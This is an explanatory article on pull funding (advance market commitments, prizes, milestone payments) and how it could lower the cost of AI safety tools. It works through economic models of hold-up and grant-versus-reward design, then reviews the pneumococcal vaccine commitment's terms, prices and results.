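# Advance market commitments and prizes for making safe technologies cheap

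## What pull funding is and why the price of safety matters

A safer version of a technology often costs more than the version it would replace. Firms that pay the extra cost must compete against firms that don't, so the safer version spreads slowly, even where every firm would be content to use it if the others had to as well. A law or an agreement can fix this by binding every firm at once. Another approach, which needs no agreement among competitors, is to lower the safer version's price until firms give up little by choosing it. Advance market commitments and innovation prizes are two ways to do this. In both, a funder promises to pay for a product that does not yet exist, and pays only if somebody delivers it. Governments and a foundation have used an advance market commitment to supply vaccines to poor countries, and a group of companies has used something similar to buy carbon removal.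 Since 2026, several writers have proposed these tools for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI).

AI firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for governments. Much of the potential harm also falls on people who neither built nor bought the system. When that harm is spread across many people or hard to trace, developers have less reason to spend money preventing it.

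The alignment researcher Jan Leike gave an early example in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from the time of the first ChatGPT. OpenAI had launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. Leike admitted that the products differed in other ways too, so the example is weak evidence. He argued more generally that customers who rent a model over the internet can switch easily, so a developer that charges even 10% more than its rivals could lose many of them.

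Competition can also push firms towards safety, at least for some kinds of harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers or it faces penalties. An agency that trains its copy to make fewer such errors has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so in the model the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may spend too little, because its safety training helps every customer and its fees capture only part of the benefit. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, and its basic version assumes the provider has no liability for accidents. Within those limits, the result suggests that outside money would do the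 most good if it funded the provider's safety work.

### Push and pull

With push funding, a funder pays for research in advance, usually through a grant, whether or not the research succeeds. With pull funding, the funder promises money in advance but pays only for a verified result. In Works in Progress' *How to start an advance market commitment* (2024), Nan Ransohoff, who helped launch the carbon removal fund Frontier, contrasts a grant from the US National Institutes of Health with the rewards that Britain's Board of Longitude offered after 1714 for a way to calculate longitude at sea. If nobody succeeds, a pull funder pays nothing. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, made this point to new AI philanthropists in a 2026 blog post. Most funders would still want some of each. The economist Christopher Snyder, who worked on the vaccine commitment, co-wrote a paper that describes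 pull funding as a supplement to push funding, not a replacement. Statecraft quotes the passage in *How to Shape a Market*, an interview with him.

The simplest form of pull funding is the innovation prize, a lump sum for whoever first or best meets a stated goal. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) separates prizes for hitting a fixed target from prizes for beating the other entrants. The Ansari XPRIZE had a fixed target, offering $10 million for the first private reusable spacecraft to reach an altitude of 100 kilometres twice in two weeks. DARPA, a research agency of the US military, instead gave $2 million to the team whose driverless vehicle finished a desert course fastest.

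An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to buy, or subsidise purchases of, a future product that meets a written specification. The funder pays only after a product meets the specification, and any supplier can qualify. In the best-known case, a $1.5 billion commitment for pneumococcal vaccines, donors added a top-up to what the buyer paid for each dose. In return, suppliers agreed to keep selling at a capped price, called the tail price, after the top-up money ran out.

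An offtake agreement is a contract to buy one supplier's future output at an agreed price if the supplier delivers. It helps a young company borrow, because a bank can see that the company has a buyer. Frontier plans to spend most of its money this way. It also makes small prepurchases, in which buyers pay before delivery. Prepurchases work much like grants, although they are written as sales.

With milestone payments, a funder splits a long project into steps and pays the firm as it completes each one. NASA used them to get private companies to build spacecraft that carry cargo to the International Space Station. The payments let firms with less capital, such as SpaceX, take part.

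An invented example shows who bears the risk of failure under each form of funding. Suppose a firm wants to build a program that monitors AI systems for dangerous behaviour. A prototype costs $1 million and has an even chance of working. Turning a working prototype into a finished product costs another $1 million, again with an even chance of success. The firm therefore ends up with a product one time in four and spends $1.5 million on average, since half the time it stops after the prototype.

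The firm needs a $6 million prize to break even, because a quarter of $6 million is $1.5 million. An AMC could offer the same sum as a $1,000 top-up on each of the first 6,000 licences, with customers' payments covering the cost of supply. An offtake agreement could offer it by setting the price of each of 6,000 licences $1,000 above the cost of supply. Milestone payments of $2 million for the prototype and $2 million for the product would be enough.

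| Form of funding | Funder pays if the prototype fails | Funder pays if only the prototype works | Funder pays if the product works | Who has wasted money if no customer wants it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | $1m | $2m | $2m | Funder |
| Prize | Nothing | Nothing | $6m | Funder |
| AMC with a top-up | Nothing | Nothing | $1,000 per licence sold, up to $6m | Firm |
| Offtake agreement | Nothing | Nothing | $6m above the cost of supply | Buyer |
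| Milestone payments | Nothing | $2m | $4m | Funder |

If all 6,000 licences sell, every row costs the funder $1.5 million on average. The rows differ in who bears the loss when a project fails. Under a grant, the firm cannot lose money. Under a prize, it loses $1 million half the time and $2 million a quarter of the time, and makes a $4 million profit in the remaining quarter. Milestone payments cap its loss at $1 million. The AMC adds the risk that customers don't buy. If they buy only 3,000 licences, the firm collects half the money, which is too little to justify the risk it took in starting the project. Clancy and colleagues note that an AMC can also include a guaranteed purchase, which moves that risk back to the funder. Real firms would want more than these break-even sums, since they have to finance the work themselves until the money arrives and may be competing with others for it.

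### Three meanings of "cheap"

"Making safety cheap" can mean inventing a cheaper method, building enough capacity for unit cost to fall, or subsidising the buyer.

An invention can cut the price of safety in one step. For example, one good idea might allow a monitoring program that needs a large model to read every output to use a small model instead, at a tenth of the cost. If other firms can copy the idea, the price falls for everybody.

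Solar panels, hard drives and televisions were all expensive at first and gradually became cheap as firms made more of them, as Ransohoff points out in Works in Progress. Economists describe this with a learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. At a learning rate of 20%, a device that initially costs $100 costs $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and about $11 after ten. But ten doublings require cumulative output to grow about a thousandfold, and no firm will build a factory to make the expensive early units unless it expects someone to buy them.

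Demand may expand production capacity without spurring invention. A 2007 US law required fuel suppliers to blend rising volumes of biofuel into what they sold, and Clancy and colleagues compare how two biofuels fared under it. Corn ethanol producers already had a mature process and met the required volumes through 2022. Cellulosic ethanol, made from the fibrous parts of plants, still needed scientific and engineering advances. Its output fell far short of the targets, and the regulator had to cut them repeatedly.

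A subsidy lowers what the buyer pays but not what the product costs to make. Poor countries could pay something for each dose of pneumococcal vaccine, but not enough to interest a drug company, so donors paid the difference. Ransohoff suggests the same for low-carbon cement, with a funder paying the "green premium" over ordinary cement while the technology is young. Buyers benefit immediately, but the price goes back up when the money runs out unless costs have fallen by then or the supplier has committed to a tail price.

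A prize mainly rewards invention. The winner collects the money for one working product, and the prize gives no reason to make a second. Ransohoff recommends a prize or a patent as the simpler choice where ordinary customers will take over from there. A purchase commitment can serve all three purposes. The funder pays per unit, which rewards production capacity, and the top-up lowers the buyer's price. The total sum is also meant to attract inventors, though cellulosic ethanol shows that demand cannot always produce the missing science. According to *Market Shaping Resources*, from the University of Chicago's Market Shaping Accelerator, a bonus on each purchase also encourages firms to develop things that customers will buy, as well as things that work in the laboratory.

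### The alignment tax

AI researchers call the price of safety the alignment tax, or safety tax. It is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts to make an AI system safe. According to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularised the term. The *Alignment Tax* entry on the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum, describes two extremes. With no tax, a developer loses nothing by aligning the system and might as well do it. With the maximum tax, an aligned system loses all its performance, so the only choices are an unaligned system or none.

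Most real cases fall in between, and the tax has several parts: computing cost, staff, delay and lost performance. Leike's essay gives estimates, now several years old, for InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback to follow instructions. His rough guess was that this work cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3 itself, counting researchers, computing and the people who rated answers. Most of that cost did not depend on the size of the model, so it would be a smaller share of the cost of a larger one. The first round took about nine months, but the team later needed only three because it could reuse data and code.

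Lost performance is harder to price, and Leike proposed measuring it by the extra computing power needed to make up for it. If the safer model has to draft two answers and keep the better one to match the original, it needs twice the computing power, and the tax is 100%. The tax can also be negative, in which case a developer needs no subsidy to adopt the method. Human raters on average preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, although an early InstructGPT did worse on some standard tests of question answering and translation.

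The higher the safety tax, the more tempted developers are to skip the safety measure. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates this with a deliberately silly proposal to build only AI as capable as that of 2010. This would keep humanity safe, but many developers would refuse because they would give up so much capability. Ease of use matters as well as performance. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a technique that adds synthetic data to a model's existing training text without a new algorithm, and argues for it partly because it changes so little of a developer's existing process.

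Christiano described two ways to deal with the tax. Developers or governments can be willing to pay it, or researchers can reduce it. Pull funding could help with both, because a donor could cover the developer's computing and salaries directly or reward a method that reduces the tax. Money cannot make up for delays or lost capability, though, so for those the developer needs a better method.

### What a funder could buy

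Safety tooling means products and methods that make AI systems safer. Monitors watch a system's activity for signs of harmful or unexpected behavior. Developers often rely on them in a safety case, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe. Interpretability tools let researchers examine a model's inner workings. In an audit, outside experts check a developer's safety and security practices. Security tools protect a model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Secure hardware can produce trustworthy records of who is running what, where and how much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes these as records that regulators or parties to an international agreement could rely on. Training methods, such as the one in *Alignment Pretraining*, change the model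 itself.

These tools are expensive for different reasons. Secure hardware has manufacturing costs, which might fall with volume. Monitoring software is nearly free to copy, and its running cost is mostly computing. The cost of an audit is mostly skilled people's time. A funder would have to know which of these costs deters developers before choosing between a prize and a purchase commitment.

Delaney's *AI safety prizes* suggests paying for devices that restrict what a data centre can do, and *Pulling on AI safety with money* gives cheap protection against the theft of model weights as another example. Such plans work only if pull funding lowers the cost of safety and the lower cost changes what developers do. Pull funding can lower the cost only if the funder can specify what it will pay for. Clancy and colleagues use AI to illustrate how difficult this can be. A policymaker may know that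 AI systems pose risks but be unable to say what a verifiably safe system would look like or how to test for one.

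## When economic theory favours paying for results

Snyder points out in his interview with Statecraft that the commercial market is the most familiar form of pull funding. A company that finds a good drug for Alzheimer's disease will earn back its research costs many times over, so he sees no need to promise it an extra reward, even though the disease does enormous harm. He thinks the same about cancer. Extra pull funding makes sense where an invention would be worth far more to society than its inventor could earn by selling it. Economists give several reasons why this happens.

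### Why a useful product may not pay its inventor

People who don't buy a product may still benefit from it. Vaccinating one child also protects the neighbours' children, because the disease spreads less, but the neighbours have no reason to share the cost. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) lists this free riding and the poverty of the buyers among the causes of weak research on vaccines for poor countries. Carbon removal is a more extreme case, since the buyer gets almost none of the benefit.

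Rivals may also copy the invention. The draft paper *Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation* (Sayed and Snyder, 2026) gives the example of a company that must spend millions of dollars on clinical trials to find new uses for an old drug. If the trials succeed, every other manufacturer can sell the same unpatented pill, and competition removes most of the profit. The paper cites an estimate that the missing research on such drugs would be worth $2–10 trillion. Patents are the usual remedy for copying, but a patent holder charges a high price, which shuts out some buyers. When most buyers are poor, even a monopoly may earn too little to cover the research.

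The hold-up problem arises when a firm has to invest before it agrees a price. Suppose a firm builds a $100 million vaccine factory and then negotiates with the only large buyer. Each dose costs $1 to produce, and the buyer offers $1.10. The firm can't get its $100 million back by refusing, so it takes the offer and loses most of its investment. A firm that expects this won't build the factory. A patent doesn't help much, because it keeps out rival sellers but doesn't reduce the buyer's bargaining power. A company selling safety software to a handful of AI developers could face the same problem.

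### How an advance promise restores investment

Kremer, Levin and Snyder built the first formal model of an AMC in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2020; published in *Management Science* in 2022). All three had advised on the pneumococcal vaccine commitment, so they were partly analysing their own work.

The model has a donor, a firm and a poor country. The country can't pay, so the donor buys vaccine on its behalf. The donor first announces its terms and puts the money in a fund it can't withdraw from. The firm sees the terms and decides how much to invest in research and factories. Then the donor and the firm bargain over how many doses the firm will supply and at what price. The fund tops up the price of each dose until the money runs out.

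An invented example shows how hold-up reduces investment. Suppose each dose costs $1 to make, and the factory space to make one dose a year costs $20 to build, or $1 a year at 5% interest. The donor values the first doses at $10 each, and the value of one more dose falls by $1 for every million doses supplied a year. A donor that owned the firm would build capacity for 8 million doses a year, because the last dose would then be worth $2, the same as its cost including factory space.

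A separate firm has to bargain after it has already paid for the factory, so the two sides split whatever the dose is worth above the $1 production cost. Suppose the firm is in a weak position and gets only a quarter of that. On a dose worth $5, it gets $1 of the $4 surplus, which just covers the factory space. On a dose worth $4, it gets 75 cents, which is too little. The firm therefore stops at 5 million doses, although the next 3 million would be worth more than they cost.

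In general, let c be the production cost of a dose, κ the yearly cost of the capacity to make it, and β the firm's share of the gains. It is efficient to build capacity until one more dose is worth c + κ, but the firm stops when one more dose is worth c + κ/β. With a share of one tenth, the firm would build only if a dose were worth $11. The donor values no dose that highly, so the firm builds nothing. With a share close to one, the firm builds close to the efficient amount.

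An AMC changes what the donor and the firm bargain over. The donor puts the subsidy in escrow, so it can't spend the money on anything else. If bargaining fails, neither side gets the money, so the firm can bargain for a share of it. If the donor could take the money back, each dollar of subsidy would cost it a dollar in the bargaining, and the promise would give the firm no extra reason to invest.

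### Products that are nearly ready

When a vaccine has almost finished its trials, the firm has already done most of the research and mainly needs an incentive to build production capacity. Kremer and colleagues found that, at this stage, a fund that pays a fixed subsidy per dose until the money runs out adds no capacity if there is only one supplier and the fund earns interest.

If the firm builds a factory half the size, it collects the subsidy half as fast, but the money still in the fund earns interest in the meantime. In today's money, the firm gets the same total either way, so it has no reason to build the bigger factory. A fund that loses value over time works better, because the firm gains by collecting quickly. A subsidy that never ends also works, but few donors can commit to one.

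A supply commitment solves this by tying the firm's share of the fund to the amount it agrees to supply. A firm that supplies half the target can collect at most half the money, however long it waits. The economists advising on the pneumococcal commitment recommended this design, and the donors adopted it. A stricter version, which the paper calls a forcing contract, pays only if the firm supplies the full efficient quantity. The table applies the paper's formulas to the invented vaccine.

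| Donor's promise | Doses the firm supplies each year | Money the donor sets aside |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 million | None |
| Fixed subsidy per dose until the fund is empty | 5 million | Any amount |
| Supply commitment | 6.4 million | $179 million |
| Payment only for the full quantity | 8 million | $90 million |

The forcing contract, the strictest of the designs, gets the most vaccine for about half as much money as the supply commitment. Under the supply commitment, the donor pays the same subsidy on every dose, including the 5 million that the firm would have supplied anyway. The donor only has to cover the firm's loss on the extra 3 million under the forcing contract, but must know the right quantity in advance. The donor should also pay for delivered doses rather than a factory, because a firm could take the money and then sell the factory, or build a shabby one and abandon it.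 Kremer and colleagues liken the forcing contract to the US government's Covid-19 deal with Pfizer, which promised about $2 billion for the first 100 million doses.

The plain fund also fails with several suppliers, under the paper's assumptions about how they bargain, while a supply commitment still adds capacity. Even without an AMC, several firms build more capacity than a monopolist would, although in some of the paper's examples adding one more competitor reduces the total.

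A firm with a nearly finished product also knows its costs better than the donor does. If the donor offers enough to keep a high-cost firm interested, a low-cost firm makes a large profit, and critics can later call it a giveaway. The donor can shrink that profit only by asking a high-cost firm for less vaccine. Snyder argues in Statecraft that when a product is valuable enough, funders should lean towards paying too much. He and his co-authors estimated that a course of Covid-19 vaccine was worth about $6,000 to society, while the most expensive cost about $60, so risking the loss of the vaccine to save a dollar would have been foolish. He also suggests making several possible targets compete for one AMC, since firms that exaggerate their costs might then lose the money to a different disease.

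### Products that are still far off

For a distant product, the donor must first persuade the firm to do the research. Suppose the firm in the example has to spend $100 million on research before it has anything to sell. Without an AMC, it expects later profits worth $62.5 million, so it doesn't start. A plain subsidy fund of $150 million would be just enough to persuade it, because the firm's quarter share adds $37.5 million and lets it break even. A plain subsidy can therefore lead to a new vaccine, even though it adds no capacity for a finished one. The firm would still supply only 5 million doses, so a donor that wanted more would need to add a supply commitment or a forcing contract.

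Distant products are also harder to describe. A donor writing ten years ahead may set a specification that a useless product could meet. Kremer and colleagues propose making the country pay a small part of the price. The country won't pay even a few cents for a useless vaccine, so no sale takes place and no money leaves the fund. They call this copayment a "kill switch". The donor can't screen out useless products itself, because once the money is in escrow, the donor and the firm both gain by approving a worthless product and dividing the fund between them.

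With a distant product, neither side knows yet what production will cost, so the firm has less private knowledge to profit from. In some versions of the model, this saves the donor enough that it prefers the distant product, even though it must also pay for research.

The number of suppliers matters too. In *Advance Market Commitments*, Kremer and colleagues note that keeping money back for later entrants reduces the reward for inventing the product first. That may be a serious loss when the goal is distant. The donor could instead commit all the money to the first supplier and rely on a long contract to cap the price and penalise supply interruptions, but such contracts are hard to write and enforce.

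The same paper warns that politics favours products that are nearly ready, even when one further from completion would do more good. Firms with something almost finished have more reason to lobby, and politicians want a success while they are still in office. It suggests launching several commitments together, some expected to produce results soon and others with long-term goals.

### Combining grants with rewards

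In the hold-up model, research always succeeds once the firm pays for it. Sayed and Snyder consider research that may fail. Several firms could attempt the same invention. Each firm knows its own cost and chance of success, but the funder knows only how these vary across the industry. The funder wants to reach a target probability of at least one success at the lowest cost to itself. It offers a grant R to every firm that tries and a reward x to every firm that succeeds. Firms earn nothing from the invention beyond these payments.

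Suppose a funder offers a grant R upfront and a reward x for success. A firm with cost c and success probability p enters if R + p·x ≥ c. A grant alone attracts every firm whose cost is at most R, however poor its chances, whereas a reward alone attracts only firms whose cost is low relative to their chance of success.

Suppose two firms could each attempt a project that costs $10 million. Firm A has a 50% chance of success, and firm B has a 10% chance. The table compares four offers.

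| Offer to each firm | Who enters | Chance of at least one success | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant of $10m | A and B | 55% | $20m |
| Reward of $20m | A | 50% | $10m |
| Grant of $5m and reward of $50m | A and B | 55% | $40m |
| Reward of $100m | A and B | 55% | $60m |

The $20 million reward attracts only A, because B's one-in-ten chance of winning it is worth just $2 million. The funder gets a 50% chance of success at an expected cost of $10 million, without knowing which firm is better. A $10 million grant to one of the two firms at random would have had a 30% chance of success.

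Adding B to gain the last five percentage points is expensive. With grants, it costs another $10 million. With rewards alone, the funder must offer $100 million per success to attract B, and must offer A the same because it can't tell the two apart. A then expects to collect $50 million for a $10 million project. The offer that combines a grant and a reward costs less than rewards alone, but it still overpays A. If the funder insists on having both firms, grants alone are cheapest.

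Sayed and Snyder prove that the cheapest offer always includes some reward, except in the extreme case where the funder needs every firm. Consider a large industry where half the firms have A's chance of success, half have B's, and a firm's cost is unrelated to its chance. If a funder that pays only grants raises them slightly, the new entrants will have the industry's average chance of success, 30%. If it adds a small reward instead, firms with better chances respond more strongly, so the next dollar spent on rewards adds 44% more expected successes than the next dollar spent on grants. If p is a firm's chance of success, the ratio of these two gains is the average of p² divided by the square of the average of p. Here it is 0.13 divided by 0.09, or about 1.44, and it exceeds one whenever firms' chances differ.

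As the reward grows, this advantage shrinks, because the firms with the best odds collect more profit. Whether the funder should keep some grants depends on how costs vary between firms. If costs are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, rewards alone are cheapest, provided the reward is below that maximum. If costs follow an exponential distribution, with many low-cost firms and a long tail of high-cost ones, adding a grant saves money.

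Many funders can offer only grants or only rewards. Grants work better when the industry has few firms or the funder needs a very high chance of success, because the funder then has to attract firms that no reasonable reward would tempt. If there are many firms, or a modest chance of success is enough, rewards are the better choice. This comparison assumes that firms know their own chances of success. For an invention that is unlikely to succeed, they may know little more than the funder does, in which case a reward can't reliably separate firms with better chances from those with worse ones.

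### Why a shared pot needs less money

Pull funders must raise enough money to cover the largest possible payout, even if they expect to pay less. Sayed and Snyder show that the cheapest way to do this is to offer a single pot, which the funder pays out in full if anyone succeeds and splits equally among the winners.

Suppose two firms like A each have a 50% chance of success and each need a reward worth $20 million if they succeed. With separate prizes, the funder must have $40 million ready in case both win. With a shared pot, a successful firm gets all of it if the other fails and half if the other succeeds, which averages three quarters, so a pot of $26.7 million is enough. The expected payout is $20 million either way, but the funder has to raise a third less with the shared pot.

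### What the models leave out

A funder can pay only for qualities that its contract describes. Clancy and colleagues contrast "work to improve pandemic preparedness", which is specific enough for a grant, with a vaccine that is at least 75% effective against two groups of coronaviruses, which a court could check. Sayed and Snyder assume that the funder can write such a contract. With a copayment, the contract can be less specific, but only if buyers can recognise a good product and care about the same qualities as the funder. Critics of vaccine AMCs have raised the case of countries that prefer a culturally acceptable vaccine to a more effective one. An AI developer choosing a safety product might likewise care most about speed or convenience.

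Open competitions can also waste work. In the example with A and B, the 55% figure holds only if the two projects fail for unrelated reasons. If both rely on the same scientific idea, and B can succeed only when A does, paying for B adds nothing. Clancy and colleagues warn that a funder backing many teams may in effect be making one bet. A grant programme can choose teams with different approaches, while a prize or an AMC has to accept whichever teams enter.

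Rivals have reason to keep their results secret. Guerra, Parisi and Sawicki, in *Rewarding Failure*, point out that information from failed research could keep other firms from repeating the same mistake, yet the law rewards only success. A shared pot makes secrecy more attractive. In the $26.7 million example, a firm that helps its rival succeed gives up half its winnings. Separate prizes remove that penalty but tie up more money. Clancy and colleagues suggest prizes for intermediate results, which would make some findings public before the main effort begins. If progress depends on teams combining their skills, they favour a managed research programme or a joint venture.

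Firms also have to pay for the work themselves until the reward arrives. Suppose A spends its $10 million at the start, waits eight years for the result and borrows at 12%. By then it owes almost $25 million, and with a 50% chance of success it needs a reward of about $50 million instead of $20 million. A government borrowing at 4% could pay A's costs up front and owe less than $14 million after the same eight years. Firms that can't borrow at all will stay out, and they may have the best ideas. Milestone payments, government loans or a grant large enough to get the firm started can help. But some firms misuse grants. Sayed and Snyder cite a $60 million American malaria vaccine programme that suffered from theft and diverted funds. Their model leaves out both the shortage of cash, which would strengthen the case for grants, and misuse, which would strengthen the case for rewards.

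Finally, the funder may not pay. A vague specification lets the funder claim the product falls short. Firms that foresee this will invest less, so the hold-up problem returns. Clear tests and an escrow account help, especially if the firm can sue when the funder tries to spend the money on something else. Governments find such promises hard to make. US agencies generally can't hold money beyond the period Congress sets, so an AMC may need an outside body to hold it. Governments may also struggle to defend a programme that shows no visible progress for years, even if firms are hard at work.

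Galasso (2020), in *Rewards versus intellectual property rights when commitment is limited*, studies a government that can't bind itself to pay cash. Under some conditions, the best arrangement is for the government to let the inventor keep the patent and to pay a reward only while the inventor sells at the cost of production. If the government didn't pay, the inventor would presumably still have the patent to fall back on.

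### Three questions for choosing a mechanism

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, and the Market Shaping Accelerator turned much of this theory into an online tool. *The Atlas of Innovation*, from the Center for Global Development, introduces the tool as a guide for government agencies and new philanthropists, including people who will become richer when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Funders say how clearly they can describe the problem, what a solution would look like and which team could deliver it. Clancy and colleagues, whose paper sets out the economics behind the tool, match the answers to types of funding as follows.

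| Can the funder describe the problem? | Can it specify a solution? | Can it identify a capable team? | Suggested starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not applicable | No | Training people and building up the field, or tax credits for research |
| No | Not applicable | Yes | Open-ended grants to researchers, or in-house science |
| Yes | No | No | Prize for the best entry |
| Yes | No | Yes | Managed research programme, joint venture or research contract |
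| Yes | Yes | No | Prize for meeting a fixed target, milestone payments, AMC or per-unit subsidy |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Purchase contract, project grant or loan |

An AMC is a natural choice only when the funder can specify the solution but can't tell who will find it. In the example with A and B, a funder that could recognise A would give it $10 million upfront, for the same 50% chance of success as a $20 million reward, and A wouldn't have to carry the risk. The Center for Global Development's *Can Pull Financing Support Both Climate and Development Goals?* likens push funding, such as this grant, to backing a horse, and pull funding, such as an AMC, to starting a race.

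According to the table, a funder that can't specify a solution can't use an AMC. It can still hold a contest for the best entry, as long as judges can compare the results.

When several mechanisms remain, Clancy and colleagues look at practical details, such as who will buy the product. An AMC or a per-unit subsidy suits a product with many buyers, while a government buying for its own use may do better with a purchase contract. If the funder needs both a new idea and someone to carry it out, Che, Iossa and Rey, in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, recommend combining a cash prize with a contract for the work, and favouring the inventor for that contract when the idea is valuable enough.

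The funder should also check who else is paying and who would do the work. A prize adds little if grants already support plenty of effort towards the same goal, although it can help turn the resulting discoveries into finished products. University scientists may care less than companies about a reward that depends on sales. In practice, the answers to the three questions are matters of degree. Clancy and colleagues offer their table as a starting point and leave later research to test whether programmes that fit it produce better results than those that don't.

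## The pneumococcal vaccine commitment and what it caused

Economists first proposed AMCs as a way to get companies to research vaccines for diseases such as malaria. When donors tested the idea, they chose a pneumococcal vaccine, which was much closer to completion. Snyder, Begor and Berndt give two reasons in *Economic Perspectives on the Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2011): pneumococcal disease was killing more than 800,000 young children a year, and donors would soon learn from a nearly finished vaccine whether an AMC could work.

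Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The drug company Wyeth, which Pfizer later bought, already sold rich countries a vaccine against seven strains. Two newer vaccines were in late-stage trials, one from Wyeth against thirteen strains and one from GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) against ten. The added strains were rare in rich countries but caused 12–25% of serious pneumococcal infections in poor ones.

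### The terms

In February 2007, the Gates Foundation and the governments of Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia and the United Kingdom pledged $1.5 billion to an advance market commitment (AMC) for pneumococcal vaccines. Gavi, a partnership that pays for vaccines in poor countries, launched the programme in 2009, and the UN children's agency UNICEF bought the vaccines. The AMC covered 73 countries. To join, a country had to already be vaccinating at least 70% of its children against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which showed that it could deliver another vaccine.

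The Target Product Profile set the minimum technical criteria for a vaccine, and an independent committee judged each product against them. According to Gavi's *1st supply agreements*, GSK and Pfizer both signed provisional contracts in March 2010, and the committee approved GSK's vaccine about three weeks later and Pfizer's in August.

Each supplier promised to supply a set number of doses a year for ten years, at a tail price of no more than $3.50 a dose. Gavi aimed for 200 million doses a year, and each supplier's share of the $1.5 billion equalled its share of that target. GSK promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the target, so it could collect up to $225 million.

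This limit is the supply commitment described earlier, which the original design lacked. Snyder and colleagues estimated its effect using rough figures for the pneumococcal market and assuming a single supplier. They found that the company would supply all 200 million doses a year with the limit and 55 million without it.

Suppliers still carried most of the risk that countries wouldn't buy. GSK had to deliver up to 30 million doses a year on request. UNICEF guaranteed to buy only 20% of a year's supply in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third, which adds up to 13.5 million of the 300 million doses in the contract. Even this small guarantee may have been important. When Snyder and colleagues modeled a company facing an even chance that demand would never appear, the company took part only if the guarantee was included.

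UNICEF and the suppliers signed contracts in five rounds.

| Date | Doses promised per year | Tail price at signing | AMC money |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | GSK 30 million, Pfizer 30 million | $3.50 | $450m |
| December 2011 | GSK 18 million, Pfizer 18 million | $3.50 | $270m |
| July 2013 | GSK 24 million, Pfizer 26 million | $3.40 | $375m |
| April 2018 | Pfizer 19 million | $2.95 | $142.5m |
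| June 2020 | Serum Institute of India 10 million | $2.00 | $75m |

In each of the first four rounds, UNICEF ordered less than Gavi's long-term forecast of demand. It was keeping money back to attract new manufacturers and get lower prices later.

### Who paid for a dose

GSK received $7.00 for each dose it delivered to a low-income country in 2011. The country paid $0.20, Gavi paid $3.30 from its ordinary budget, and the AMC donors paid a $3.50 top-up. A child needed three doses, so the vaccine for one child cost $21.

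The AMC paid GSK a subsidy of $3.50 a dose, so GSK's $225 million share ran out after about 64 million doses, or 21% of the contract. After that, GSK had to keep selling at the tail price, also $3.50, which the country and Gavi paid between them. If UNICEF bought all 300 million doses, GSK would receive $1.275 billion, or an average of $4.25 a dose, of which only 75 cents would come from the AMC.

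Gavi therefore faced a much bigger bill than the AMC donors. Snyder and colleagues calculated that buying the full 200 million doses a year for ten years would cost Gavi $6.3 billion, about four times the donors' $1.5 billion. Nobody had set that money aside, and companies had reason to doubt that Gavi would always have it. The economists suggested that future AMCs reserve money for the tail price as well as the top-up.

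Pfizer's first price cut also shows how much suppliers valued certainty. In 2013, it agreed to lower its tail price to $3.30 on all its remaining doses, including those under older contracts. In return, Gavi gave a financial guarantee covering 80% of the doses due between 2013 and 2015.

The Serum Institute's contract divided the same $7.00 differently. UNICEF's price table, *Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccine* (2024), lists a price of $2.00 paid by the country and Gavi, plus a top-up of up to $5.00. At the full $5.00 per dose, the company's $75 million would run out after 15 million doses.

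### Children vaccinated and lives saved

Kremer and colleagues reported in 2020 that companies had developed three vaccines, which had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. By 2016, 60 of the 73 countries were using a pneumococcal vaccine. By 2018, nearly half of the infants in Gavi countries were getting all three doses, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Gavi (2020) put the number of children protected at 225 million.

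Estimates of lives saved are much less certain than the number of children vaccinated. An earlier evaluation for Gavi estimated that the vaccines had prevented 230,000–290,000 deaths through 2015. Medical Xpress' *Expanding use of pneumococcal conjugate vaccines could save 700,000 children* (2024) reports that researchers in London and Singapore modelled 112 low- and middle-income countries and put the number of children saved by 2030 at almost 700,000. That is about the same total as Kremer and colleagues reported, but for more countries and ten more years, so at least one of the estimates must be far off. Both are well below the 7 million child deaths that donors originally hoped to prevent by 2030.

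Coverage has kept rising. In 2025, 71% of the world's infants received three doses of pneumococcal vaccine, as did 70% of those in Africa, according to Secure PCV's *Historic Milestone*, a July 2026 statement from a network of vaccine experts. India, which joined late and at first vaccinated in only a few states, reached 97%. Gavi's latest total is 73 million children immunised in 2025, but that counts every vaccine it supports (*Strong progress in lower-income countries underscores need for sustained investment in immunisation*, 2026).

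The Serum Institute now sells Gavi countries the cheapest dose, at $1.55. In UNICEF's 2024 table, Pfizer charged them $2.75 a dose and GSK $2.90, both in four-dose vials. Many middle-income countries outside Gavi pay $12–15 or more a dose.

A lower price hasn't been enough to make countries switch. Only nine low- and middle-income countries were using the Serum Institute's vaccine in April 2026, according to Secure PCV's *What's new in pneumococcal disease control?* (2026). Pneumococcal vaccine took about 30% of Gavi's vaccine budget for 2021–2025. Countries used to have less to gain by switching, but Gavi now gives each one a single pool of money, so a country that chooses a cheaper vaccine can spend the savings on another one.

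### Would it have happened anyway?

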